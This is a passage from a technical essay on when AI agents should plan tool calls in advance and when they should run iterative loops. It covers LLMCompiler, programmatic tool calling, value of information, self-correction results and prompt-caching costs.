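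| Movie recommendation | 72.5%, 20.5 s | 77.0%, 7.4 s | 77.1%, 5.5 s |
| ParallelQA | 89.1%, 35.9 s | 87.3%, 19.3 s | 89.4%, 16.7 s |

OpenAI's feature achieved most of the speedup while keeping the loop, so running calls in parallel does not by itself justify planning a whole task in advance. The graph saves further model calls when a task has several layers of dependent steps. For example, to answer a question about whether Florida or New York spends more on health care, counting public and private spending, an agent has to run four searches, add two pairs of numbers and compare the totals. The OpenAI agent needs a separate model call for each layer, while LLMCompiler's planner plans them all in one call.

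The accuracy gain on movie recommendation came from looking up every film. Each problem gives four films and asks which of four others is most similar to them, so the agent should look up all eight. Without the extra instructions, ReAct stopped before the eighth film on about 85% of problems, while LLMCompiler looked up all eight on 99%. A fixed plan has an advantage here because the agent does not decide after each result whether to stop.

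On HotpotQA with the open model Llama 2 70B, ReAct made more than four searches on about 10% of questions, usually in an endless loop, and got under 10% of these right. LLMCompiler got around 50% of the same questions right with two searches. In other cases, ReAct did better than the fixed graph because it tried another name for the same thing after its first search failed. Kim and colleagues put such cases at under 3%, but this test offers few chances for them to occur. Its questions ask for a comparison of two named things, so the first result rarely matters to the second search.

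ParallelQA has a similar limitation, because Kim and colleagues excluded failed searches by choosing only questions that the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article could answer. Across three runs of the 113 questions, LLMCompiler gave 36 wrong answers. Kim and colleagues traced only three to the planner, which, for instance, gave a step the wrong placeholder. Most of the others came from the tools, especially the mathematics tool, which sometimes picked the wrong quantity or mishandled units. This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could connect steps correctly when each search returned what the plan expected, but little evidence about plans whose searches return something else.

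Some tasks do not fit into one graph. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. For example, 2, 4, 4 and 7 can be combined as 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. LLMCompiler used one model to propose partial solutions, another to rate them and a simple function to keep the best. The next proposals depended on which candidates the function kept, so the planner made a new plan for each cycle.

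### Programs with branches and loops

Each cycle in the Game of 24 follows the same rule, so a program can run the cycles as a loop. If the code can call the proposing and rating models as functions, it can repeat the cycle until a result reaches 24 without calling a planner again. Kim and colleagues noted in 2023 that an agent could write simple if-else branches into its plan in advance. Current products do this with ordinary programming languages.

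In Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling* describes the process for Claude models. The model writes Python code that calls tools as functions, and the code runs in an isolated container. At each tool call, the code pauses while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result, then continues from the same point. The model sees only the final output, which includes intermediate results only if the code prints them.

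Anthropic gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept within their budgets. A program for this could be as short as:

```
for person in team:
    spent = total(get_expenses(person))
    if spent > get_limit(person):
        print(person, spent)
```

With one direct call per employee, the agent would make 20 round trips and the model would read thousands of expense items. The program looks up the same items but prints only the people who overspent. The model has to know how to test for overspending, but it can write that test before it sees any amounts. A branch can also choose between tools. In another of Anthropic's examples, the program reads a file in full if it is small and fetches a summary if it is large.

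Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls its version Code Mode. Varda and Pai described how it turns tool descriptions into functions in the programming language TypeScript in *Code Mode*, the post that introduced it. They objected that in an ordinary loop, the model often reads a result only to copy it into the next call. They also suspected that models write code better than tool calls because their training data contains far more real code. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* documentation, updated in June 2026, recommends the method for dependent calls, loops and branches, and recommends direct tool calls for simple tasks with a few known tools. It still describes Code Mode as experimental.

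Published results suggest that programs help most when there is a lot of data to filter. On a project-management test with 75 tools, Anthropic found that programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the agent made only one or two sequential calls per turn. Scores stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8% because writing and running a program adds overhead. These are Anthropic's internal figures, but the pattern is more believable because the second result goes against the company's interest.

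The gains in accuracy came from web search. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) tested agents that wrote code to filter search results before reading them. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Across two tests and two models, the average gain was 11 points with 24% fewer input tokens, although price-weighted token cost rose for Opus 4.6. These agents still searched, read the filtered results and searched again, so their scores support filtering by code but aren't evidence that an agent can plan a whole search in advance.

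*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison that also needs careful interpretation, tested 14 models on 309 tool-use problems. Scripts did at least as well as direct calls for 11 models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, often produced scripts with broken line endings. Scripts were also better for long lists. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out direct calls when it needed about 70 at once, but a script made all 100 calls in the longest test.

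The same study included chains of up to 20 dependent calls, where the newest Claude models scored much higher with scripts. However, the functions in the test were stand-ins that returned only their own arguments, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself and write it into the script. It could not do this with a real database lookup, so the chain results do not show how well a program handles values that the model cannot predict.

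### False expectations and missing steps

The limits of the three devices are easiest to see in the notation used earlier. In an iterative loop, the model reads the observations o₁ to oₜ₋₁ before it chooses the action aₜ. The three devices settle more in advance:

- Placeholders and graphs: aₜ = toolₜ(xₜ). The plan fixes the tool, and earlier results fill in parts of its input xₜ.
- Program: aₜ = g(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁). The model writes the rule g before it sees any result.

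A placeholder can carry any value into a step, but it cannot change the kind of step. The ReWOO paper describes plans that search Wikipedia for a person and then ask a language model to extract the person's age from the article. If the article doesn't give an age, the second step has nothing to extract, and the plan has no step that looks elsewhere. A program could include a second search for this case, but only if the model anticipated it while writing the program. In a loop, the model can respond to the missing age when it sees the article, without having anticipated it.

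Programs depend even more on correct expectations about the form of a result. Code that looks for a field called `total` fails if the tool calls it `amount`, whereas a model reading the same record would usually recognize the field. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured this in a pre-registered experiment, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before the main runs. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) Three open models worked on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. In one condition, they wrote scripts with a description of what each tool returns, including field names and types. In another, they were told only that the result would be a dictionary or a list.

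| Model | Direct calls | Scripts, results described | Scripts, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, scripts did at least as well as direct calls for all three models and used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse than with direct calls, while Qwen lost almost nothing. The agents could run up to three scripts per task, which gave them some chance to learn from a first failure, but this was often not enough for Gemma and Nemotron. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other agents. Still, the drops of 23 and 40 points are too large to ignore, and adding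 descriptions takes little work. Anthropic also tells developers to document the format of what their tools return.

Fixing the plan before the model reads any untrusted text also makes it harder for that text to redirect the plan, because an instruction hidden in a web page may corrupt a value but cannot add a step.

When the model must interpret a result before choosing the next step, the program has to stop and return the result to the model. Anthropic lists such tasks as a weak fit for programmatic calling. Carey, in *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same main title, follows an agent that has to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. Its first program searches Cloudflare's catalogue of more than 2,500 operations for the relevant ones. The model reads the list and writes a second program to find out which kinds of rule exist. A third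 lists the rules already in place, and a fourth fetches their settings. The agent is still running an iterative loop, with a short program in each round. The post reports using about 1,000 tokens instead of 1.17 million, but this saving comes from keeping the catalogue out of the prompt, not from the number of rounds.

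## When another round can change what the agent does

An agent does not need a new round just because a tool has returned a result, since a program the model has already generated can respond to that result without another model call. Another round is worth running only if some possible observation would change a later decision for the better. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, which Ronald Howard formalised in 1966.

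Let a be an action, U(a) the usefulness of its outcome, o an observation and E an average weighted by probability.

- Acting now: V₀ = maxₐ E[U(a)]
- Acting after the observation: V₁ = Eₒ[maxₐ E[U(a) | o]]
- Value of information: V₁ − V₀

V₀ is the expected value when the agent picks the one action that does best on average, and V₁ is the expected value when it picks the best action for each possible observation, averaged over those observations. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville points out that a test with five possible results leads to five revisions of the probabilities and five possible best decisions. If the same action is best after every result, V₁ equals V₀ and the observation has no value. The agent should run another round only when V₁ − V₀ is larger than the round's cost.

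Suppose an agent has to cancel one of a customer's two orders, and there is a 70% chance that the customer means the newer one. If the agent acts now, it is right 70% of the time. Asking the customer would make it right every time, so the answer is worth 30 percentage points of accuracy. Now suppose the agent can only run a check that picks the correct order 60% of the time. If the check picks the older order, the probability that the customer means the newer one falls to 61%, so the agent should still cancel the newer one. The check has no value because the agent would cancel the same order whatever the result. If the check were right 80% of the time, picking the older order would lower the probability to 37%. The agent would then cancel the older order instead, and the check would be worth 10 points.

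The formula is hard to apply to real agents because nobody knows the probabilities. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, points out that a run shows what happened with a tool call or without it, but never both. Researchers can avoid this problem with artificial tasks. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent must plan with some facts missing and can ask a person who knows them. For each fact, a solver computes how much worse the plan could be if that fact stayed hidden, so the value of a question does not depend on anyone's opinion.

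Some agents already use this rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one in *Value of Information* that questions the user only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Models left to decide for themselves do less well. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared models that never used a tool, always used it or chose when to use it, and found that their choices were often not the best ones for individual problems.

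In theory, an observation that takes no resources to obtain cannot make a single decision-maker worse off, because the decision-maker can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that this may not hold when several parties interact. For example, traders can be worse off if an outcome becomes public before they trade. It also may not hold for language models, because a model may fail to ignore useless text in its prompt. A round that adds no useful information can therefore lower accuracy as well as waste tokens.

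### When a fixed sequence is enough

Suppose that nothing in the environment is random and that the agent knows its starting state and the exact effect of every action. Let xₖ be the state at step k, uₖ the action, and f the rule that gives the next state, so that xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). A loop chooses uₖ = μₖ(xₖ), where μₖ is its policy for that step. The agent can compute all of these actions before taking the first one. It starts with u₀ = μ₀(x₀), which leads to x₁ = f(x₀, u₀), then computes u₁ = μ₁(x₁), and so on to the end. The resulting list contains the same actions as the loop and reaches the same states. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture slides, states that open-loop control is as good as closed-loop control in deterministic problems.

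The condition that the agent knows everything is strict, and it can fail even when the environment is deterministic. A company database may return the same record every time, but an agent that has not read the record cannot predict its contents, so it has to plan for them as it would for a random outcome.

*Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization* (Russo, 2023) uses a two-game chess match to show what feedback can add. Bold play wins less than half the time and otherwise loses, while timid play either draws or loses. Suppose that bold play wins 45% of games, timid play draws 90%, and a tied match goes to one deciding game of bold play. If the player must choose the style for both games in advance, the best plan wins the match 42.5% of the time. A player who starts boldly and then plays timidly only when ahead wins 53.7% of the time. Russo notes that people often call such a gap, here 11 percentage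 points, the value of information. The player can still write down the whole rule for responding to the first result before the match starts.

### How much adapting can gain

In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) named a general measure of the value of feedback, the adaptivity gap. It is the largest ratio, across all instances of a problem, of the best adaptive policy's expected value to the best fixed policy's. They studied a knapsack with limited capacity and items with known values but random sizes. The packer learns an item's size only by putting it in, and an item that overflows the knapsack earns nothing.

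The same problem can be stated as finishing jobs before a deadline. This example, adapted from one by Dean and colleagues, uses jobs that an agent must finish within an hour. Each finished job is worth one point, and if a job has two possible times, they are equally likely.

| Job | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A | 12 or 36 minutes |
| B | 48 minutes |
| C | 24 or 54 minutes |

If the agent fixes the order A, B, C, it always finishes A and finishes B half the time, for an average of 1.5 points. No other fixed order does better. An adaptive agent also starts with A, but then does B if A took 12 minutes and C if A took 36. It averages 1.75 points, so the ratio of its average to that of the best fixed order is 7/6.

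Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most 4 for this problem, and found instances where it gets arbitrarily close to 5/4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found instances with a ratio of 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37, so the worst-case ratio is between 1.37 and 4. They also studied a harsher version in which an overflow forfeits everything already packed, where letting the packer look inside once can multiply the best expected value by up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. They mention the cost of repeated prompts to a language model as one reason to study policies that adapt only a few times.

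The constants do not carry over to agents in general. Suppose a lookup returns a code that could be any of N equally likely values, and the next step has to enter it. An agent that reads the code first always succeeds, while one that must write it out in advance succeeds once in N attempts. The ratio of their success rates is therefore N, which has no upper limit. However, the gap disappears if the agent planning in advance can write a placeholder that is filled in with the code after the lookup.

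### Results that fill a slot and results that choose a step

The code has a high value of information, but there is no benefit in having the model read it, because software can copy it into the next call. The same is true of the parent company in the Instagram question and the count of nine in the sprint problem. These results supply a value for a step the agent has already chosen. Other results determine which step comes next. After an empty search, for example, the agent may need to try a different source, and after finding the answer it should stop.

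The same call can return either kind of result. If the agent looks up Instagram's parent company and gets Meta, the result fills a slot. If it gets two companies or none, the agent has to decide what to do. Whether a loop is worthwhile therefore depends on how often such results occur and whether a rule written in advance could handle them. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), which proposes a programming language for agents, similarly distinguishes the possible next steps from the data that each step reads or changes. In its terms, "model-guided routing" is a model call during execution that picks the next step.

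This kind of routing is necessary only when the choice takes judgement. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that an ordinary program control the run and call the model only for steps that need reasoning. For an open-ended job, such as looking for security problems in a codebase, the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, while the model decides what to do at each step.

### Twenty closed containers

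Suppose an agent has to find a key that is equally likely to be in any of 20 closed containers. If it follows a fixed list to the end, it has to open all 20 to be certain of finding the key. If it looks after each opening and stops when it finds the key, it opens (1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5 containers on average.

The observations are useful only because they let the agent stop. An empty container makes the key more likely to be in each of the others, but by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change the order. It can therefore write the whole search in advance:

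```
for box in boxes:
    if "key" in open(box):
        take("key", box)
        break
```

The table compares this program with three other methods and excludes any final call to report the result. In one of those methods, the model lists five containers at a time and reads the results after each list.

| Method | Containers opened, on average | Model calls, on average | Total cost if both cost 1 |
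|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 20 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Lists of five | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Iterative loop | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Program with a stop condition | 10.5 | 1 | 11.5 |

The loop opens 9.5 fewer containers than the fixed list but makes 9.5 more model calls. It uses fewer resources overall only if opening a container takes more than calling the model. Reading the results after every fifth container keeps most of the saving in openings with far fewer calls. The program does better than all the others because its check uses almost no resources.

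The program needs a condition that a machine can check, such as whether the word "key" appears in a list of contents. If the agent were looking for a good present, the program would have to ask a model about each container. Those calls could still be short, since each would cover only one container's contents. Clues are harder to handle. If one container held a note saying the key was in the kitchen, an agent in a loop could go straight there, while this program would continue through its list in order.

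### Rounds with no outside feedback

An agent can also use a round to review its own work without tool results or human comments, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. They repeated the review once and compared the results with a version that used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

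| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

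Reviewing never helped without the correct answers. The gains in the last column come from a rule that no deployed agent could follow. The rule also makes improvement almost automatic, because a right answer can never become wrong, and on a multiple-choice test like CommonSenseQA even random guesses would raise the score. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the same rule.

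A review helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) models repeated checking and revision as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The simplest version has two states, right and wrong. Let A be the current share of right answers, p the chance that a review corrects a wrong answer, and q the chance that it spoils a right one.

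- Change in accuracy after one review: (1 − A)p − Aq
- Accuracy at which reviews stop helping: p / (p + q)

If each review corrects a wrong answer with probability p and spoils a correct one with probability q, an agent whose accuracy is above p / (p + q) becomes less accurate with each review. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy even if it seldom spoils an answer, because it has very few wrong answers to repair.

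In later experiments, the balance was much better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on several tasks, including SAT and BBEH. In a SAT problem, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and the table shows its multiple-choice part.

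| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers on SAT, it corrected about 73% of the wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong. On BBEH, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, review lowers accuracy if the starting accuracy is above 34%, and Haiku started at 35%. Across BBEH problem types, review tended to help more where answers were easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

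These results overturn the general conclusion from 2023 but leave one of Huang and colleagues' objections unanswered. A review takes one or two extra model calls, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether using those calls for fresh attempts would have helped more.

Results still vary among the newest models. *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models notice when errors in a simulation matter, had 13 models review their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 mistakes and introduced 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but models trained to reason at length gained little and took much more time.

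Several more rounds can help when a model is good at judging its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and checks them itself. Hard proofs often did not fit into one attempt, even with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but the model could recognise when its proof was incomplete. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, its proofs improved as the maximum number of attempts rose from one to eight. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that a 2025 system by Huang and Yang used existing, publicly available models and reached the olympiad's gold-medal level by repeatedly verifying and refining its proofs.

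For smaller models, most of the improvement usually comes from the first review. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on six tasks with up to three rounds of correction. When the agent kept a revision only if it raised an internal score, rounds after the first did not improve results and sometimes made them slightly worse. When it kept every revision, the 4-billion-parameter model continued to improve, while the 8-billion-parameter model peaked in the second round.

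Reviewing in a separate session may help because models are bad at spotting errors in text they have just written. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often missed errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. It therefore proposes having a fresh session of the model review the work. But in *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), follow-up rounds of questions and answers reduced the benefit of a separate session, as reviewers started to evaluate the discussion instead of the work.

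Most developers now avoid the problem by using outside feedback. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that almost every new system it covered based its criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running code, a retrieved document or a solver's output.

### Why more computation can help without new facts

The second round repaired many wrong answers to SAT problems, although in theory it has no value of information because a SAT formula contains everything needed to solve it. The theory doesn't account for these repairs because V₀ assumes the agent finds the best action without using any computation. Real agents have limited computation and may not find it on the first try.

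*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that an observer with limited computing power can gain usable information just by computing. For such an observer, the paper argues, it is misleading to say, as classical information theory does, that applying a fixed rule to data cannot add information to it. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules and its own practice, without records of human games. The paper is mainly about training data, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that works on a problem for another round.

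Repeated attempts can also help by averaging out mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If it makes three attempts with independent errors, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If all three attempts contain the same mistake, voting gains nothing. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with a single answer and 88.2% with a vote over nine answers. When copies of the model debated each other, also producing nine answers, they solved 83.0%. Most of the benefit evidently came from having several attempts, and the discussion seems to have reduced it.

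### Repeated attempts under a token budget

An agent that uses tools may gain less from repeated attempts, because each attempt can retrieve the same unhelpful pages. Simhadri (2026), in the ACL workshop paper *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash by comparing a single ReAct run with four more expensive methods. Majority voting and CoT self-consistency combine several attempts. TCAR revises the answer after the run, without new tool calls. Reflexion has the agent criticise a failed attempt and try again, up to seven times in all.

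Each cell gives the gain over ReAct in percentage points, followed by the tokens used as a multiple of ReAct's.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAR | +0.9, 1.35× | +1.5, 1.71× | +10.2, 1.28× |
| Majority voting | +6.1, 3.04× | +1.1, 3.07× | +3.5, 3.07× |
| CoT self-consistency | +4.4, 3.86× | +4.5, 4.29× | +12.0, 3.75× |
| Reflexion | +7.7, 5.08× | +16.2, 5.34× | +9.0, 1.53× |

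Combining several attempts took three to more than four times as many tokens. On the two tests that depend on searching, the gains were 1 to 6 points. CoT self-consistency used about 596,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer on HotpotQA and 85,000 on GSM8K. Simhadri explains that different attempts at an arithmetic problem tend to reason differently, whereas search attempts often find similar evidence and repeat the same errors. This explanation fits the results for CoT self-consistency and TCAR, but not those for majority voting, which gained more on HotpotQA than on GSM8K.

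Simhadri used the correct answers to decide when to stop Reflexion's retries, so these results have the same flaw as the last column of Huang and colleagues' table. A deployed agent could not stop this way, so its accuracy and costs would differ. Still, Reflexion solved 40 Fever problems and 11 HotpotQA problems that no other method solved, which suggests that some hard cases need another search. Nearly all of its most expensive runs used all seven attempts and still failed.

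The large gains on GSM8K should also be read with some caution. A single ReAct run scored about 76%, although GPT-4 had reached 95.5% on a sample of the same test in 2023 without tools. The ReAct setup was probably making Gemini miss problems it could have solved directly, and revision may only have recovered those answers.

Extra steps can also leave too few tokens for the answer if the budget is small. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, compared a single call to GPT-5.4 mini with an agent that planned its searches, checked its arithmetic and sources with ordinary code, and repaired mistakes. They used 1,000 questions about financial reports and counted input tokens at a discount because they are cheaper. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% of answers right and the agent got 0.1%, because planning used up nearly all its budget. At 1,500 tokens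 the agent led by 24% to 20.6%, and at 42,000 by about 44% to 40%. The result at 42,000 is less favourable to the agent than it looks, because the researchers limited the single call's answer to 256 tokens at every budget, so it could not use the extra tokens for longer reasoning.

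## What each round costs in tokens, time and money

Nolasque and colleagues applied the same discount to all input tokens, but providers charge much less for input that the model has recently processed, which makes up most of what a loop reads. A loop can therefore read several times as many tokens as a single-pass agent and cost about the same.

### Input tokens in both arrangements

*ReWOO* includes an equation for each arrangement. Let F be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt (the instructions, worked examples and question), k the number of steps, and d the number of tokens each step adds, including the thought, tool call and result. In a loop, the first call has F input tokens, the second has F + d, and the last has F + (k − 1)d. In single-pass planning, the planner has F input tokens, and the solver has roughly F plus the whole plan and its results.

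- Iterative loop: kF + d(1 + 2 + … + (k − 1)) = kF + dk(k − 1)/2
- Planner and solver: about 2F + dk

The second line is approximate because the solver does not need the worked examples. It also assumes that a planned step and its result are as long as a step in the loop.

With F = 3,000, d = 500 and k = 10, the loop reads 30,000 + 22,500 = 52,500 tokens, and the planner and solver together read 6,000 + 5,000 = 11,000. The difference is (k − 2)F + dk(k − 3)/2. Here, resending the fixed prompt adds 24,000 tokens and resending the history adds 17,500. The first term grows linearly with the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. At 50 steps, the loop reads 762,500 tokens and the planner and solver read 31,000. At two steps, the loop reads slightly fewer tokens than the planner and solver.

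### What providers charge for repeated text

With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same text. Each prompt in a loop is the previous one with text added at the end, so the provider can reuse the calculations for almost all of it.

In the ten-step example, the fixed prompt and nine steps of history account for 7,500 of the loop's 52,500 input tokens. The other 45,000 are repeats of these. If a repeated token costs a tenth of the normal price, the loop's input costs as much as 12,000 ordinary tokens (7,500 + 4,500). The planner and solver can't reuse each other's cache because their prompts start with different instructions, so their input still costs as much as 11,000 ordinary tokens. Caching therefore cuts the gap from 41,500 tokens to the equivalent of 1,000.

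Google Cloud currently discounts cached tokens by 90% for its Gemini models and charges the standard price to create the cache. Anthropic and OpenAI charge extra for cache writes but sometimes discount reads more heavily. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, writes cost 1.25 times the input price and reads cost between 0.025 and 0.1 times, depending on the model. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for writes on GPT-5.6 and later models, and 0.1 or 0.05 times for reads.

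The table applies these prices to the example. The last three columns give the cost of all input in equivalents of ordinary input tokens.

| Arrangement and prices | Write | Read | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, no caching | – | – | 20,000 | 52,500 | 762,500 |
| Loop, Gemini | 1× | 0.1× | 6,500 | 12,000 | 101,000 |
| Loop, GPT-5.6 and many older Claude models | 1.25× | 0.1× | 7,750 | 13,875 | 107,875 |
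| Loop, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.25× | 0.05× | 7,000 | 11,625 | 71,125 |
| Loop, Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25× | 0.025× | 6,625 | 10,500 | 52,750 |
| Planner and solver, no caching | – | – | 8,500 | 11,000 | 31,000 |

At five steps, the cached loop costs less than planning in advance at every provider's prices. At ten steps, the two are close in cost, and at 50, the loop costs 1.7 to 3.5 times as much. Caching reduces the part of the cost that grows with the square of the number of steps but does not remove it, so planning in advance still saves a good deal of input cost on long tasks.

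The comparison changes again when a service runs many similar tasks in quick succession, because everything in the fixed prompt except the question is already in the cache when a task begins. With cache reads at a tenth of the normal price and no surcharge, the ten-step loop costs the equivalent of 9,300 tokens, and the planner and solver together cost 5,600. Both save money, but the planner and solver save more because the fixed prompt is over half of what they read.

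### When the cache fails

These figures assume that every repeated token comes from the cache. By default, Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes and restarts the clock for free each time a request uses it. The clock runs from the start of the request, so if the model takes four minutes to respond, the harness has about one minute to run a tool and send the next request. A slow test suite could take longer. If the entry expires before the tenth call of the example, that call has to process and store all 7,500 tokens of its prompt again, which raises the total from 13,875 to 21,925 at the prices in the table's third row. A developer can pay twice the input price for cache writes to keep an entry for an hour instead.

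OpenAI keeps cache entries for at least 30 minutes, or for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. It warns that requests in the same session can still miss the cache, because the data is stored on individual machines and a busy system may send the next request to a different one. When Google Cloud caches text automatically, it deletes the text within 24 hours, usually sooner.

A change near the start of the prompt also prevents reuse of everything after it. Common causes are a timestamp in the instructions and a new entry in the list of tools. Summarising the history has the same effect. When Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, the next call must process that version as new text, though later calls cost less because their prompts are shorter.

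*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saved in a research agent that searched the web and had a 10,000-token system prompt. The researchers ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method. With the best method for each model, caching cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two figures are close to the 77% saving in the worked example at Gemini's current prices. Most of the saving came from caching the system prompt, and caching the conversation as well added little. The researchers filled the cache with warm-up calls before each test and recorded those costs separately, so an agent that starts with an empty cache would save somewhat less.

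### Measured token use in coding agents

Coding agents run much longer loops than the example. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model solving a coding problem in a single round. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, although each output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one.

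Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 993 million tokens used, 94.8% were cache reads, 4.9% were cache writes and 0.4% were output. At Anthropic's standard prices, with five-minute cache writes, reads would account for about 54% of the bill, writes for 35% and output for 10%.

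The amount of cached text per call grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of what the agent reread came from earlier tasks in the same session. The researchers estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut energy use by about 60%. They also estimate from their energy model that rereading cached text takes over a quarter of the energy needed to process it from scratch, so the price discount for cached text may be larger than the saving in computation. Nobody has checked the model against measured energy for such long prompts.

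In shorter runs, the fixed prompt matters more to the cost than the history does. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, examined Claude Code runs that averaged about 4.5 rounds in their main experiment. They attributed about 75% of the cost to the system prompt and tool definitions, and about 3% to tool output. Their strongest compression method removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. In the notation above, compression reduces d, but if the agent then needs extra rounds to recover missing details, k rises and the agent has to resend the whole prompt in each extra round.

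Planning can save more by reducing the number of rounds. In *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code planned each repair as a change to a graph of the program, made the edit and then checked that the graph had changed as planned. The agent still worked in a loop, but it had a clear point at which to stop. In one example, the ordinary agent used 50 model calls and 2.70 million tokens on a problem that the planning agent solved with 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. Tokens fell by a larger share (four-fifths) than calls (about two-thirds) because the avoided calls would mostly have come late in the run, when prompts are longest.

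Over 158 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the method used slightly under half as many tokens as the ordinary agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about three-quarters as many with Claude Sonnet 5, with no significant change in the number of problems solved. On this benchmark, the ordinary Haiku agent used about two-thirds of its tokens after its first substantial edit, rereading files, inspecting changes and running tests. Much of the saving probably came from stopping these checks at the right point, which an iterative loop can also learn to do.

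### Output tokens and repeated thinking

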